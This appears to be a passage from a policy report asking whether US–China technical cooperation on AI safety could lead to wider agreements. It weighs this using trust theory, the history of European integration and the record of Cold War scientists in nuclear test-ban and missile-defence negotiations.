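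Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) note that this theory is demanding in *Roundtable XI-4*, a published debate about the book. Only one of Wheeler's three cases, the end of the Cold War, produced both trust and agreement. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, formed a bond over a private lunch in 1998 and later held a summit in Lahore. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, did not share their trust and destroyed the peace process by attacking India at Kargil. In the third case, Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader never met.

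Janice Stein adds two cases that do not fit well. Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, but Stein argues that Sadat's 1977 visit to Israel convinced most senior Israeli leaders that Egypt wanted peace, and a lasting treaty followed. Wheeler replies that Begin was not among those convinced and that the treaty needed American mediation. In the second case, Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un professed great trust in each other but reached no agreement on North Korea's nuclear weapons. Wheeler allows that one or both may have been faking that trust.

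Safety cooperation faces a more severe form of the problem that ended the Lahore process. In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2019) argue that bonds form when people meet in person, keep outsiders out, and share a focus and a mood. Engineers who spend weeks together in a secure laboratory might meet those conditions better than presidents at a summit. But the engineers cannot sign an agreement, and their trust would have to spread to ministries, armies and leaders who took no part in the work. Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that Wheeler does not explain how trust spreads even from a leader to the leader's own government.

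### When intentions change

Even a perfect signal shows only what a government intends at the time. In the earlier example, opening the data centres raised trust to 0.92. If a trustworthy government has more than a one in 14 chance of becoming untrustworthy before the pact takes effect, trust falls back below 6/7 and the rival should refuse. An election or a change of leader could easily create a risk that large. With verification, which lowers the threshold to one third, the rival could still accept if the chance were as high as 64%.

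Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem and treat it as especially serious for AI. They consider an adversary that fears the United States will gain a decisive advantage from AI and use it to threaten the adversary's survival. The adversary can start a preventive war or trust American promises of restraint. In their model, it holds back only if the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being overrun. If the adversary would lose 20 from war and 100 from being overrun, it prefers war when that chance is above one in five.

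A "power shift" problem makes matters worse, because penalties that would restrain the United States today might mean little to it once it was dominant. Simply spending money to show good faith would therefore fail. Both a restrained and an aggressive America would want to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one would gain more by avoiding it, so it would spend at least as much to appear harmless. Public promises are somewhat better, since breaking them damages a country's reputation, but a dominant state might not care. Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that apply only if the United States breaks its word. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing it would lose them if it attacked. They accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

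Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about the more realistic case in which adversaries doubt that AI will bring such an advantage, or that America would abuse it. Several modest measures together might then reassure those adversaries enough. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", which requires no sacrifice and proves little. But they think regular talks can help governments renew assurances when leaders change, learn whether the other side believes them, and build contacts and channels for negotiating and monitoring more demanding commitments. By this reasoning, most of the value of a US–China AI dialogue depends on whether the two governments eventually use it to negotiate something that an untrustworthy state would refuse.

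## The record of European integration

Neofunctionalism should explain integration best in Western Europe, because Haas developed the theory by studying integration there. Since 1951, through a series of agreements, countries that had fought two world wars against each other have built a single market, a shared currency and a court whose rulings bind national governments. Scholars disagree about how far the earlier agreements caused the later ones, and the answer differs from one agreement to the next.

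### Coal, steel and a joint army

In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under joint control. Germany's neighbours feared that it would again dominate both industries while they lacked the materials to rebuild. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Coal and Steel Community treaty in April 1951. The treaty created a High Authority that could fine firms, a Council of Ministers that had to approve important measures, and a court. Haas expected that firms and unions that gained from the joint market would come to depend on it, and that other industries would ask for the same treatment.

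Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, followed the Community through its fifty years and found little evidence that cooperation on coal and steel led to wider integration. When members opened the common market in February 1953, they abolished tariffs and quotas that nobody was applying. Governments kept the real barriers, which were cheap loans, hidden subsidies and price controls. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms ignored its rules on published prices, and it allowed them to deviate from those prices by up to 2.5%. French and Italian steel producers sued, and the court struck the concession down. Alter and Steinberg remark that this left the High Authority as the only party truly held to the rules.

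During a coal glut in the late 1950s, the High Authority asked governments to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas. West Germany, France and Italy refused. Governments made such a declaration in 1981, for steel. By then, years of national rescues had failed, and the United States was accusing European firms of selling steel below cost. The treaty was also due to expire in 2002, so governments could grant extraordinary powers without worrying that those powers would keep growing. The intervention helped to shrink the industry, and many observers expected more joint management to follow. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, governments refused to repeat the intervention.

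The European Coal and Steel Community had a precise task, expert staff and legal powers, which is more than anyone proposes for American and Chinese AI testers. But the need for it did not last. The feared shortage of coking coal never became critical, because transport got cheaper and American coal was plentiful. Once the danger passed, most governments preferred to protect their own steelmakers.

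The next project was a European Defence Community, a joint army that would include German soldiers. The six governments signed the defence treaty in May 1952, two months before the coal and steel treaty came into force (Moroff, 2017), so success with coal and steel cannot have led them to sign. The Korean War and American pressure to rearm West Germany are better explanations. These dates complicate the common view among historians that the project's defeat was the first failure of spillover. France's rejection of the treaty in August 1954 is a fairer test of spillover than the signing, since coal and steel had by then been under shared institutions for two years. French politicians were still unwilling to share an army. West Germany joined NATO, the American-led alliance, in May 1955, which settled the question of German soldiers without any European authority over defence.

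### Euratom and the common market

In April 1955 two foreign ministers put forward rival plans on the same day. Jan Willem Beyen of the Netherlands wanted a common market for the whole economy. Paul-Henri Spaak of Belgium wanted to extend integration to energy, transport and atomic power, a plan favoured by Jean Monnet, who had drafted Schuman's proposal. Spaak's plan was close to neofunctionalism in practice because it moved from one technical sector to the next. According to Lynch's *Towards Common Market*, the French government at first supported neither plan.

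Atomic energy seemed a good candidate to lead European integration. It was new and expensive, few national industries had grown up around it, and scientists would do much of the work. France soon gave it priority over the common market. In 1956 the Suez Crisis disrupted Europe's oil supplies and made a shared energy policy more attractive. According to *The failure of Euratom*, a history from CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre, France then made concessions on the common market while West Germany became more flexible about atomic energy. The six signed treaties for both on 25 March 1957, creating the European Economic Community and the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom.

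Euratom's importance was already fading. CVCE's *Historical context* notes that the Euratom negotiations lagged behind those on the common market, partly because the governments could not agree on a joint plant for enriching uranium. France wanted the plant and had military uses for it. It also hoped that Euratom would stop West Germany from using American help to overtake the French nuclear programme. France's partners mostly wanted affordable electricity.

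These aims soon divided the members. CVCE's *Why the EAEC failed* describes how France backed reactors that ran on natural uranium, which it could supply itself, while its partners bought reactors and enriched fuel from the United States. Euratom signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in November 1958. Étienne Hirsch, who headed Euratom's commission from 1959, wanted strong powers over nuclear development, but West Germany objected to paying Euratom's prices for fuel and French President Charles de Gaulle objected to its authority. Hirsch lost the post in 1962.

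Euratom also had trouble over money, because members insisted on a "fair return", with each getting back in contracts and facilities roughly what it had paid in. It therefore scattered its research centre across four countries. The treaty gave it no means of coordinating national research programmes, so these duplicated one another. Meanwhile, fears of an oil shortage receded. Within a few years, Euratom's own research programmes had shrunk to little more than keeping equipment running.

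The common market had advantages over Euratom that had little to do with how technical it was. Thousands of firms and farmers wanted access to customers across the border, and no government could give them that by itself. A government that wanted a reactor, by contrast, could buy one from the United States. Nuclear technology also had military value, so any discovery a member shared could help another country's weapons programme or industry. Advanced AI resembles nuclear technology more than trade in consumer goods, and Euratom's members were allies, unlike the rivals discussed in this report.

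Euratom probably did most for wider integration before it was established. France wanted it, so West Germany could offer flexibility on it in return for the common market. Rivals could make similar trades over AI, for instance if one side wanted a joint test badly enough to make a concession elsewhere. In such a deal, the demand for cooperation would produce the concession, even if the cooperation later failed.

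Whether cooperation on coal and steel helped to produce the common market is harder to settle. Niemann and Schmitter describe the 1957 treaties as spillover. Alter and Steinberg's evidence supports a more limited version of that claim. Negotiators used the coal and steel treaty as their template and copied its preliminary ruling procedure, which are both examples of adjacent spillover. Under that procedure, national judges refer questions of European law to the European court. It later became one of the main ways European law spread.

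The coal and steel experience may also have helped for a reason Haas did not have in mind. Governments had learned they could ignore the High Authority when they wished, which made a second set of institutions less frightening. They still gave the new European Commission weaker means of enforcement, without the High Authority's power to fine rule-breakers.

### The empty chair and high politics

For several years the common market grew quickly, and the theory seemed to be right. Then in the spring of 1965 the Commission proposed a package that combined money for farm subsidies, which France wanted, with more power for itself and the European Parliament. This was the kind of cultivated spillover Haas had described. De Gaulle responded by withdrawing French ministers from Brussels for six months. The crisis ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise, which in practice let any government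 block a decision that threatened a vital national interest.

Soon after the boycott, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann published the best-known attack on neofunctionalism, *Obstinate or Obsolete* (1966), which contrasted a "logic of integration" with a "logic of diversity". Under the logic of integration, a government accepts some losses because it expects larger gains elsewhere, and ambiguity helps because each member can hope that the final result will suit it. Under the logic of diversity, which applies to matters such as foreign policy and defence, governments are suspicious of ambiguity and would rather rely on themselves than gamble on an uncertain joint process. No amount of profit from cheaper imports makes up for a loss on these matters.

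Hoffmann argued that success would bring this problem closer, because economic cooperation raises questions about membership, foreign policy and the purpose of the enterprise that experts cannot answer. The members had already failed to agree on energy and on British entry, and their different histories and relations with the superpowers pulled them apart. He thought functional methods suited small states best, because welfare makes up more of their politics and they do badly in ordinary bargaining. Large powers have less to gain. That is discouraging for the United States and China, the largest powers in the system and the ones most absorbed in high politics.

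The later record supports part of this argument. Member states have kept control of their armies for sixty years, but they have also adopted a common currency and common border rules, both of which affect the core of sovereignty. The European Union has also remained for decades between cooperation among states and a new state, although Hoffmann claimed that this middle ground was unstable and that schemes like the Community must "either snowball or roll back".

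The boycott is weaker evidence for Hoffmann than it first appears, because historians dispute de Gaulle's motives. In *Charles de Gaulle and Europe*, Moravcsik argues that commercial interests, especially those of French farmers, drove de Gaulle's European policy, and that documents overwhelmingly support this view. *The Sources for Choice for Europe* (2019), which examines the evidence behind Moravcsik's work, cites memoirs in which de Gaulle rejected any arrangement that would let foreigners decide the fate of the French people. Politicians can claim nobler motives in their memoirs than they really had. If farmers were de Gaulle's main concern, the crisis was a hard bargain over subsidies rather than proof that states will not share sovereignty.

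Haas also conceded, in *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975), that neofunctionalists had failed to allow for the possibility that "actors' motives change". A group that supports integration for one reason can lose interest when its priorities shift. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), he listed three assumptions that governments had stopped meeting since 1968. They no longer moved towards a definite set of final institutions, no longer put regional partners ahead of outsiders when the two conflicted, and no longer made policy in small, separate steps. From the start, the United States and China would not meet the second assumption, since both have partners they value more than each other.

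Rosamond (2005), in *The uniting of Europe and the foundation of EU studies*, replies that readers have mistaken Haas's 1975 essay for an obituary for neofunctionalism. On this reading, the theory always allowed for people to learn and change their minds, and the essay drew attention to this. But a theory that can accommodate growth, stagnation and retreat after the fact gives little guidance about which to expect.

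### National bargains and lock-in

Other critics doubted that integration had weakened governments. The economic historian Alan Milward argued in *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992) that governments used integration to rebuild their authority at home after the war, because a European market helped them deliver jobs, farm incomes and welfare. Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*, place Milward among the intergovernmentalists, who see the main decisions as deals between national governments.

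Andrew Moravcsik turned this view into a general theory. In his account, powerful domestic groups, mostly firms, shape what each government wants. Governments then bargain, and those that need a deal least get the best terms. Finally, the governments create joint institutions just strong enough to make each other keep their word. Commission officials have little influence, because governments can find the information they need without them.

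The Single European Act, signed in 1986, suits this theory fairly well. It extended majority voting and committed members to completing an internal market by the end of 1992. The Act makes more sense as a bargain among governments whose economic views had converged than as the result of steady spillover, which should not have needed twenty years to recover from the empty chair crisis. By the mid-1980s, Alter and Steinberg note, François Mitterrand's France had embraced the market and could join Helmut Kohl's West Germany and Margaret Thatcher's Britain in supporting freer trade. The same change in views ended their support for joint management of steel, so it was not a general enthusiasm for Europe. Neofunctionalists can answer that there would have been no internal market to complete without the earlier customs union, a working Commission and years of court rulings against trade barriers.

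The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the European Union and set the course for a common currency, offers evidence for both sides. Once money could move freely across borders, governments found it harder to run separate currencies with stable exchange rates, which is the expected kind of functional pressure. Yet many historians also stress France's wish to bind a reunified Germany. The treaty also placed foreign policy and policing in separate "pillars" that governments controlled more tightly. In a history of France's European policy, Sutton sees this structure as an echo of de Gaulle's failed 1961 plan for a union of states.

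In a 1996 reply to the intergovernmentalists, Paul Pierson argued that even if governments write every treaty, they lose some control between treaties. Politicians think about the next election, so they accept long-term consequences they have not examined. The Commission and the court use their powers in ways governments did not foresee. By the time governments notice, firms have invested on the basis of the new rules, and changing a treaty requires unanimity. Governments therefore begin the next negotiation from a position that none of them chose.

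Alec Stone Sweet and several co-authors looked for this process in data. He and Thomas Brunell found that national courts referred more cases to the European court in countries that traded more with other members. His later work with Neil Fligstein linked the growth of trade and litigation to the growth of European rules and lobbying. Traders run into national barriers and sue, judges strike the barriers down, and the resulting trade produces more disputes and more demand for common rules.

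These patterns fit spillover, but economic growth and a more liberal political climate could also have raised all of these quantities. The coal and steel record also shows that lawsuits are not enough to integrate markets. Alter and Steinberg count 226 coal and steel cases between 1953 and 1963, yet governments kept their steel markets largely separate. From 1964 to 1969 the court heard only about five and a half such cases a year, perhaps because the High Authority was making few decisions worth contesting.

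### Crises since 2010

Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016), in *Failing Forward*, combined the two schools. Governments with different preferences settle on the least that all of them can accept, which leaves institutions incomplete. The gaps later cause a crisis, and governments respond with another partial deal that deepens integration and leaves new gaps. The paper's example is the euro. Members gave up their own currencies without creating a common budget that could help a country in trouble. When Greece came close to bankruptcy, the members first made limited loans and then accepted joint supervision of banks and a much larger role for the European Central Bank, both of which they had resisted.

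The migration crisis of 2015 had a similar origin. Countries had abolished checks at their shared borders while making the first country asylum seekers entered responsible for them. This system could cope only with small numbers. Spillover theory again predicts a common solution. Governments expanded joint work on monitoring borders and processing arrivals, but several refused to carry out a legally binding scheme to relocate 160,000 refugees.

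Hooghe and Marks explain the contrast by what countries stood to lose if they refused to cooperate. The collapse of the euro would have hurt creditor countries as well as debtors, but a country far from the Mediterranean lost little by turning refugees away, whatever the others did. By the same reasoning, a future AI disaster would push rivals towards agreement if both expected to suffer from failing to agree, and much less if one thought it could protect itself alone.

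*A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), an earlier paper by the same two authors, made a broader challenge. It argued that decisions about integration had moved from officials and lobbyists to elections and referendums, where national identity can matter more than economic advantage and voters can reverse what experts have built. Haas and Moravcsik had both said little about voters.

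Brexit is the strongest evidence for this argument. Hooghe and Marks report that Britain sold 43.4% of its exports to the European Union in 2016. Both older theories implied that such dependence would keep Britain close to the EU, and some intergovernmentalists expected it to leave in name but stay in the single market. It left the single market as well. Decades of joint rules and dense trade had made leaving more damaging, but a majority of voters and then a government still chose to leave.

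The record since 2010 does not consistently favour one theory. Webber (2019) concludes that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic theories described the Union's overall direction well. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021), revisiting their argument after Brexit, still find that the crises prompted reforms even as they damaged the Union. Hooghe and Marks concede that all three schools "resist decisive falsification", which is a reason to be wary of claims that Europe proves spillover works.

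### Defence since the invasion of Ukraine

Defence is the hardest test, and there is recent evidence on it. Bora (2026), in *Isomorphic Spillover and Its Limits*, traces how the Commission used its existing authority over research, industry and economic policy to enter defence, where the treaties give it no powers. It gained an €8 billion defence fund for 2021–2027, then €310 million in grants for joint arms purchases, and in 2025 a scheme offering up to €150 billion in loans. Each legal precedent made the next easier. This looks like spillover from civilian policy into high politics.

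Bora argues, however, that internal pressures would not have been enough. The Commission had wanted a role in defence since the 1990s but made its largest gains only after threats from outside the Union had grown. *How to arm a pacifist* (2025), published by the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, dates the turning point to February 2025, when US Vice President JD Vance told a Munich audience that America could no longer reconcile its global commitments with a Europe that underinvested in defence. Governments agreed the loan scheme three months later. The Commission's earlier work affected how they responded and how quickly, but it was not why they acted.

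The new money has also changed little relative to its size. National governments still decide which threats to prepare for and which weapons to buy. Bora cites an estimate that 90% of defence procurement is done nationally, and Commission figures in which the non-European share of arms transfers rose from 60% to 78% after the invasion. Poland ordered tanks and jets from South Korea because it needed them quickly. France and Germany want different things from their planned joint fighter, since only France needs one that can land on an aircraft carrier.

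Carleton University's *Europe's Fragmented Shield* (2025) reports that 81% of Europeans support a common defence and security policy, although leaders such as Hungary's Viktor Orbán were able to obstruct decisions. Public opinion was therefore not the main obstacle. The Commission has gained influence over the financing of weapons but almost none over their use, even though the member states are friendly, share an enemy and have popular support.

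### Attempts outside Europe

Haas and his colleagues wanted a general theory of integration, and Rosamond stresses that they meant to draw hypotheses from Europe and test them elsewhere. Haas and Schmitter turned to Latin America in 1964, and others studied East Africa.

Economic integration in Central America seemed promising at first. Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua and Costa Rica formed a common market in the early 1960s under the guidance of economists and planners, and trade among them grew several times over within the decade. But new factories clustered in Guatemala and El Salvador, while Honduras and Nicaragua felt they were paying more for their neighbours' goods and getting little in return. In 1969 El Salvador and Honduras fought a brief war, set off by disputes over migrants and land, and the following year Honduras put tariffs back on its neighbours' goods. Expert-run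 cooperation had not given the two governments enough reason to avoid fighting, and the unequal gains had added to Honduran resentment.

Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania began with more integration than Western Europe had. Under British rule they had shared a currency, railways, a postal service and a customs union. After independence they gave up the common currency and disagreed about Kenya's larger share of industry, and Idi Amin's seizure of power in Uganda in 1971 divided them further. Their East African Community collapsed in 1977, an example of spill-back that happened despite many functional links and the high costs of separation.

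These cases make it less likely that shared technical services are enough by themselves to produce spillover. In both regions, the members distrusted each other's politics and watched closely who was gaining more. The cases do not prove that spillover is impossible outside Europe, since poor countries with new governments differ from rich ones in many ways.

### Europe's conditions and the American–Chinese case

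Western Europe had several supports for integration that the United States and China would lack.

| Condition | Western Europe | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| A court | Firms could sue, and national judges could refer cases | No joint court |
| A commission | Permanent staff who could propose common rules | Separate delegations that answer to their own governments |
| Shared allies | The United States protected all six founders | Each treats the other as a leading security concern |
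| Open interest groups | Firms, farmers and unions could press for common rules | Independent groups can organise freely only in the United States |
| Cost of leaving | High for the single market and the euro | Low, because there is little joint work to lose |

A court matters most after governments have agreed on rules, because it can enforce commitments they no longer want to keep. In 2018 Poland tried to remove senior judges by lowering their retirement age. Other governments could not punish it, since Poland and Hungary were prepared to veto sanctions against each other. The European Court of Justice suspended the law, and Poland reinstated the judges within weeks. The United States and China have both rejected international rulings on security matters, over Nicaragua in 1986 and the South China Sea in 2016 respectively. They are unlikely to give judges more authority over their most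 advanced AI than they accepted in those disputes.

The lack of a commission would matter earlier. European officials kept proposals, such as those on defence, under consideration for years until events made them acceptable. Two national delegations can do this only if both keep considering the same proposal through changes of leadership and periods of hostility.

Shared protection is the hardest condition of European integration to replace in the case of the United States and China, because no outside power could reassure both about each other. Even with that protection, the founding members of the European project refused to merge their armies.

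Reusing earlier work requires much less. If something else had already led American and Chinese officials to negotiate a wider agreement, they could borrow an agreed definition of an AI incident or a joint testing procedure, as the negotiators of 1957 borrowed from the coal and steel treaty.

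## Case histories of scientists in nuclear arms control

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on how each country could check the other's nuclear weapons and tests. This problem held up several agreements, some of which were later reached. The scientists may have removed an obstacle to agreements that both governments already wanted, or they may have persuaded a government to accept an agreement it would otherwise have refused. Persuasion would be the stronger form of spillover, but there is much less evidence for it.

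### Experts as a source of policy

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard definition of an epistemic community in 1992. It is a network of experts who share goals, beliefs about causes, and standards for judging whether a claim is sound. Governments turn to these experts when a problem is so uncertain that officials do not know what their own interests require. The experts can then influence what a government wants as well as how it pursues it.

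Emanuel Adler applied the concept to nuclear arms control in the same year. In his account, American strategists and scientists worked out around 1960 why two enemies might both be safer with limits on their weapons. The Kennedy administration adopted many of their ideas, which then reached the Soviet Union through official talks and scientific meetings. The community Adler described was national, because its members developed the theory of arms control among themselves before contact with Soviet experts spread it.

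In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives more weight to contacts between the two sides. He concludes that transnational groups at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

### The Conference of Experts

By 1957 radioactive fallout had turned many people against nuclear testing. President Eisenhower refused to negotiate a ban until scientists had agreed on how to detect violations. Khrushchev suspected a delaying tactic and objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he gave way in May 1958. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

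The experts soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and under water by their sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion sends out only seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The accepted way to tell the two apart was by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it move down at some of them. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

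*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining over a monitoring network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, enough to identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted Penney's plan. Inspectors might still have to visit between 20 and 100 suspicious sites a year, and the experts did not settle who could order a visit.

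The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to suspend testing for a year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961. This was adjacent spillover, since Eisenhower had made the experts' agreement a condition for talks.

But the experts had removed an obstacle that Washington had created, and the wish for a ban predated the conference. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March. A declassified American paper published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, shows that by April Eisenhower's science advisers thought a lasting halt would preserve America's technical lead. Scientists helped to create the American wish for a ban, as Adler's theory would suggest, but they did so by advising their own president, before they met the Soviet delegation.

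### New data and old loyalties

The technical agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. In January its negotiators told the Soviet delegation that, based on these tests, many more earthquakes than expected would resemble a given explosion. Penney's network would therefore reliably identify only events above about 20 kilotons, not five. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavern might produce a signal 300 times weaker.

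A second group of experts met in late 1959 and failed to resolve the dispute. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) reconstructs their arguments from the verbatim records. Soviet scientists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, while the Americans kept them. The two sides also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. The Americans derived the formula *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, where *M* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists derived *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* from the same American explosions.

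At 20 kilotons these formulas differ by only about 0.1, but at one kiloton they differ by 0.55. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this gap had a large effect on the estimated number of earthquakes stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, defended the cavern theory alongside Latter, who opposed a ban. Barth found no reason in the records to think that either side was insincere. By Peter Haas's definition, though, these scientists were not an epistemic community, because they could not agree on what counted as a reliable reading. They had agreed more easily in 1958, when they had only one explosion to discuss.

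The 1958 experts were closer to the truth than their critics. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. They also estimate that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have performed about ten times better than the United States said it needed in 1963. The experts' joint finding was roughly right, but it lost out to a badly mistaken US finding, and governments did not learn this until long after the negotiations ended.

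### The partial ban of 1963

In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to tests in the oceans and the lower atmosphere, which countries could detect without inspectors. Khrushchev refused. In August 1962 the West offered a similar draft treaty that also covered space, and the Soviet Union rejected it because it allowed underground tests. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted such a ban, and within weeks negotiators completed a treaty almost identical to the 1962 draft.

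The Cuban Missile Crisis had occurred in between, and both Barth and Richards and Zavales credit it with pushing the two sides towards agreement. Because the draft barely changed, political events explain the agreement better than any technical discovery does. Both countries had also just finished their largest series of tests, so they had less to lose by stopping.

Scientists had tried to make a wider test ban possible. In 1962, at one of the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings of scientists from East and West, three American and three Soviet participants suggested sealed automatic seismic stations. These "black boxes" would need no foreign staff, and the Soviet government took up the idea after the Cuban missile crisis. British Pugwash (2025) counts the meeting among the influences on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the Soviet government would accept only three boxes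 on its territory and offered two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven boxes and eight to ten inspections. The final treaty included neither boxes nor inspections. During the last negotiations in Moscow, the Americans tried to arrange a meeting between their seismologist and Soviet colleagues, but were told that none were available.

The scientists' main contribution was to show which nuclear tests governments could ban without admitting foreign inspectors. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, because it still allowed underground tests. Countries carried out more than 1,500 of these over the next thirty years, about one a week.

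### Pugwash and missile defence

The strongest evidence that scientists changed what a government wanted comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for interceptors that could shoot down incoming missiles.

Many Soviet scientists did not at first see why defensive weapons would be dangerous. American scientists argued that the cheapest response to a missile defence was to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. They also thought missile defences would make a crisis more dangerous. A defence works best against retaliation from an enemy whose forces have already been weakened by an attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first.

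Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines whether this argument reached Soviet leaders through Pugwash, relying largely on Evangelista's research. There is good evidence that it reached Soviet scientists. At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, the head of the Soviet delegation, Mikhail Millionshchikov, defended missile defence. Two Americans who met him both then and later that year, after more informal meetings, reported that he had become more sympathetic to the American view. When the conferences began in 1957, scientists from the two countries had almost no other way to discuss such questions, so it is plausible that he would not have changed his mind without the conferences.

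The evidence that scientists then persuaded Soviet leaders is much weaker. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* (1989) credits Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government. Soviet scientists had access to the leadership, but Rani found very little evidence of what they told leaders. In June 1967, about three years after Millionshchikov's change of mind, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin still rejected limits on missile defence when American leaders proposed them at a summit. By the time Soviet leaders came to favour limits, they had also heard the argument from American officials. Or they may simply have concluded that their interceptors would not work, and that giving them up was therefore an easy way to get a treaty.

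Rani considers it about equally likely that Soviet advisers had all lost faith in the technology and that leaders still needed persuading. If we assume a 50% chance that, if leaders needed persuading, scientists rather than American officials persuaded them, the overall chance that Pugwash was decisive is 25%. That would be impressive for a series of private conferences, but Rani chose this case as a possible big success, which makes it hard to generalise to other dialogues, as a doctoral researcher pointed out in a comment on the study.

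The Americans already had the argument against missile defence when they arrived, so the meetings did not produce it either. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* finds that the West influenced the East more than the reverse. This supports Adler's account, in which one country's experts develop an idea and their foreign colleagues adopt it.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, announced a unilateral halt to Soviet testing. President Reagan did not want a ban, and his administration refused to join, arguing that it still had warheads to test and could not verify a halt. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, suggested that private organisations could verify one.

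In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations near nuclear test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), an account by three physicists who took part in these efforts.

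The team set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, and later put instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise. The instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because small explosions are easier to distinguish from distant earthquakes at those frequencies. The Soviet Union conducted no nuclear tests during this work until it ended its testing halt in February 1987. The researchers used chemical explosions to measure how well the rock carried seismic waves, and Soviet seismologists joined similar work in Nevada in 1988.

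The presence of Americans near a secret test site mattered more politically than anything they measured. Many members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, disliked the project. When Gorbachev asked whether it should go ahead, Velikhov replied that the Americans were "already here", according to the account he later gave von Hippel (2013, *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*). In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate followed six years later. Negotiators completed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but the United States has not ratified it and it has not entered into force.

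Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing began almost a year before the stations existed, so they cannot have caused it. They did weaken an American argument against joining the halt, that compliance could not be verified, and Congress responded. The administration kept testing anyway, so verification was probably not its main objection.

A later demonstration by the same network had a similar result. American negotiators had argued that nobody could distinguish nuclear cruise missiles on ships from conventional ones. In July 1989 Soviet physicists used a detector on a helicopter to pick up neutrons from a warhead on a Soviet cruiser from up to 70 metres away. But the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) included no verified limit on these missiles. Washington agreed only to a political ceiling of 880 missiles for each country.

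In 1991, a private expert came closer to making governments want an agreement. At a workshop, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Under the resulting deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium between 1993 and 2013 and earned about $17 billion. But the Soviet Union was collapsing and short of money in 1991, so this case is weaker evidence about what scientists can achieve when governments are still rivals.

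### The Joint Verification Experiment

The official experiment of 1988 concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both said they were complying, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

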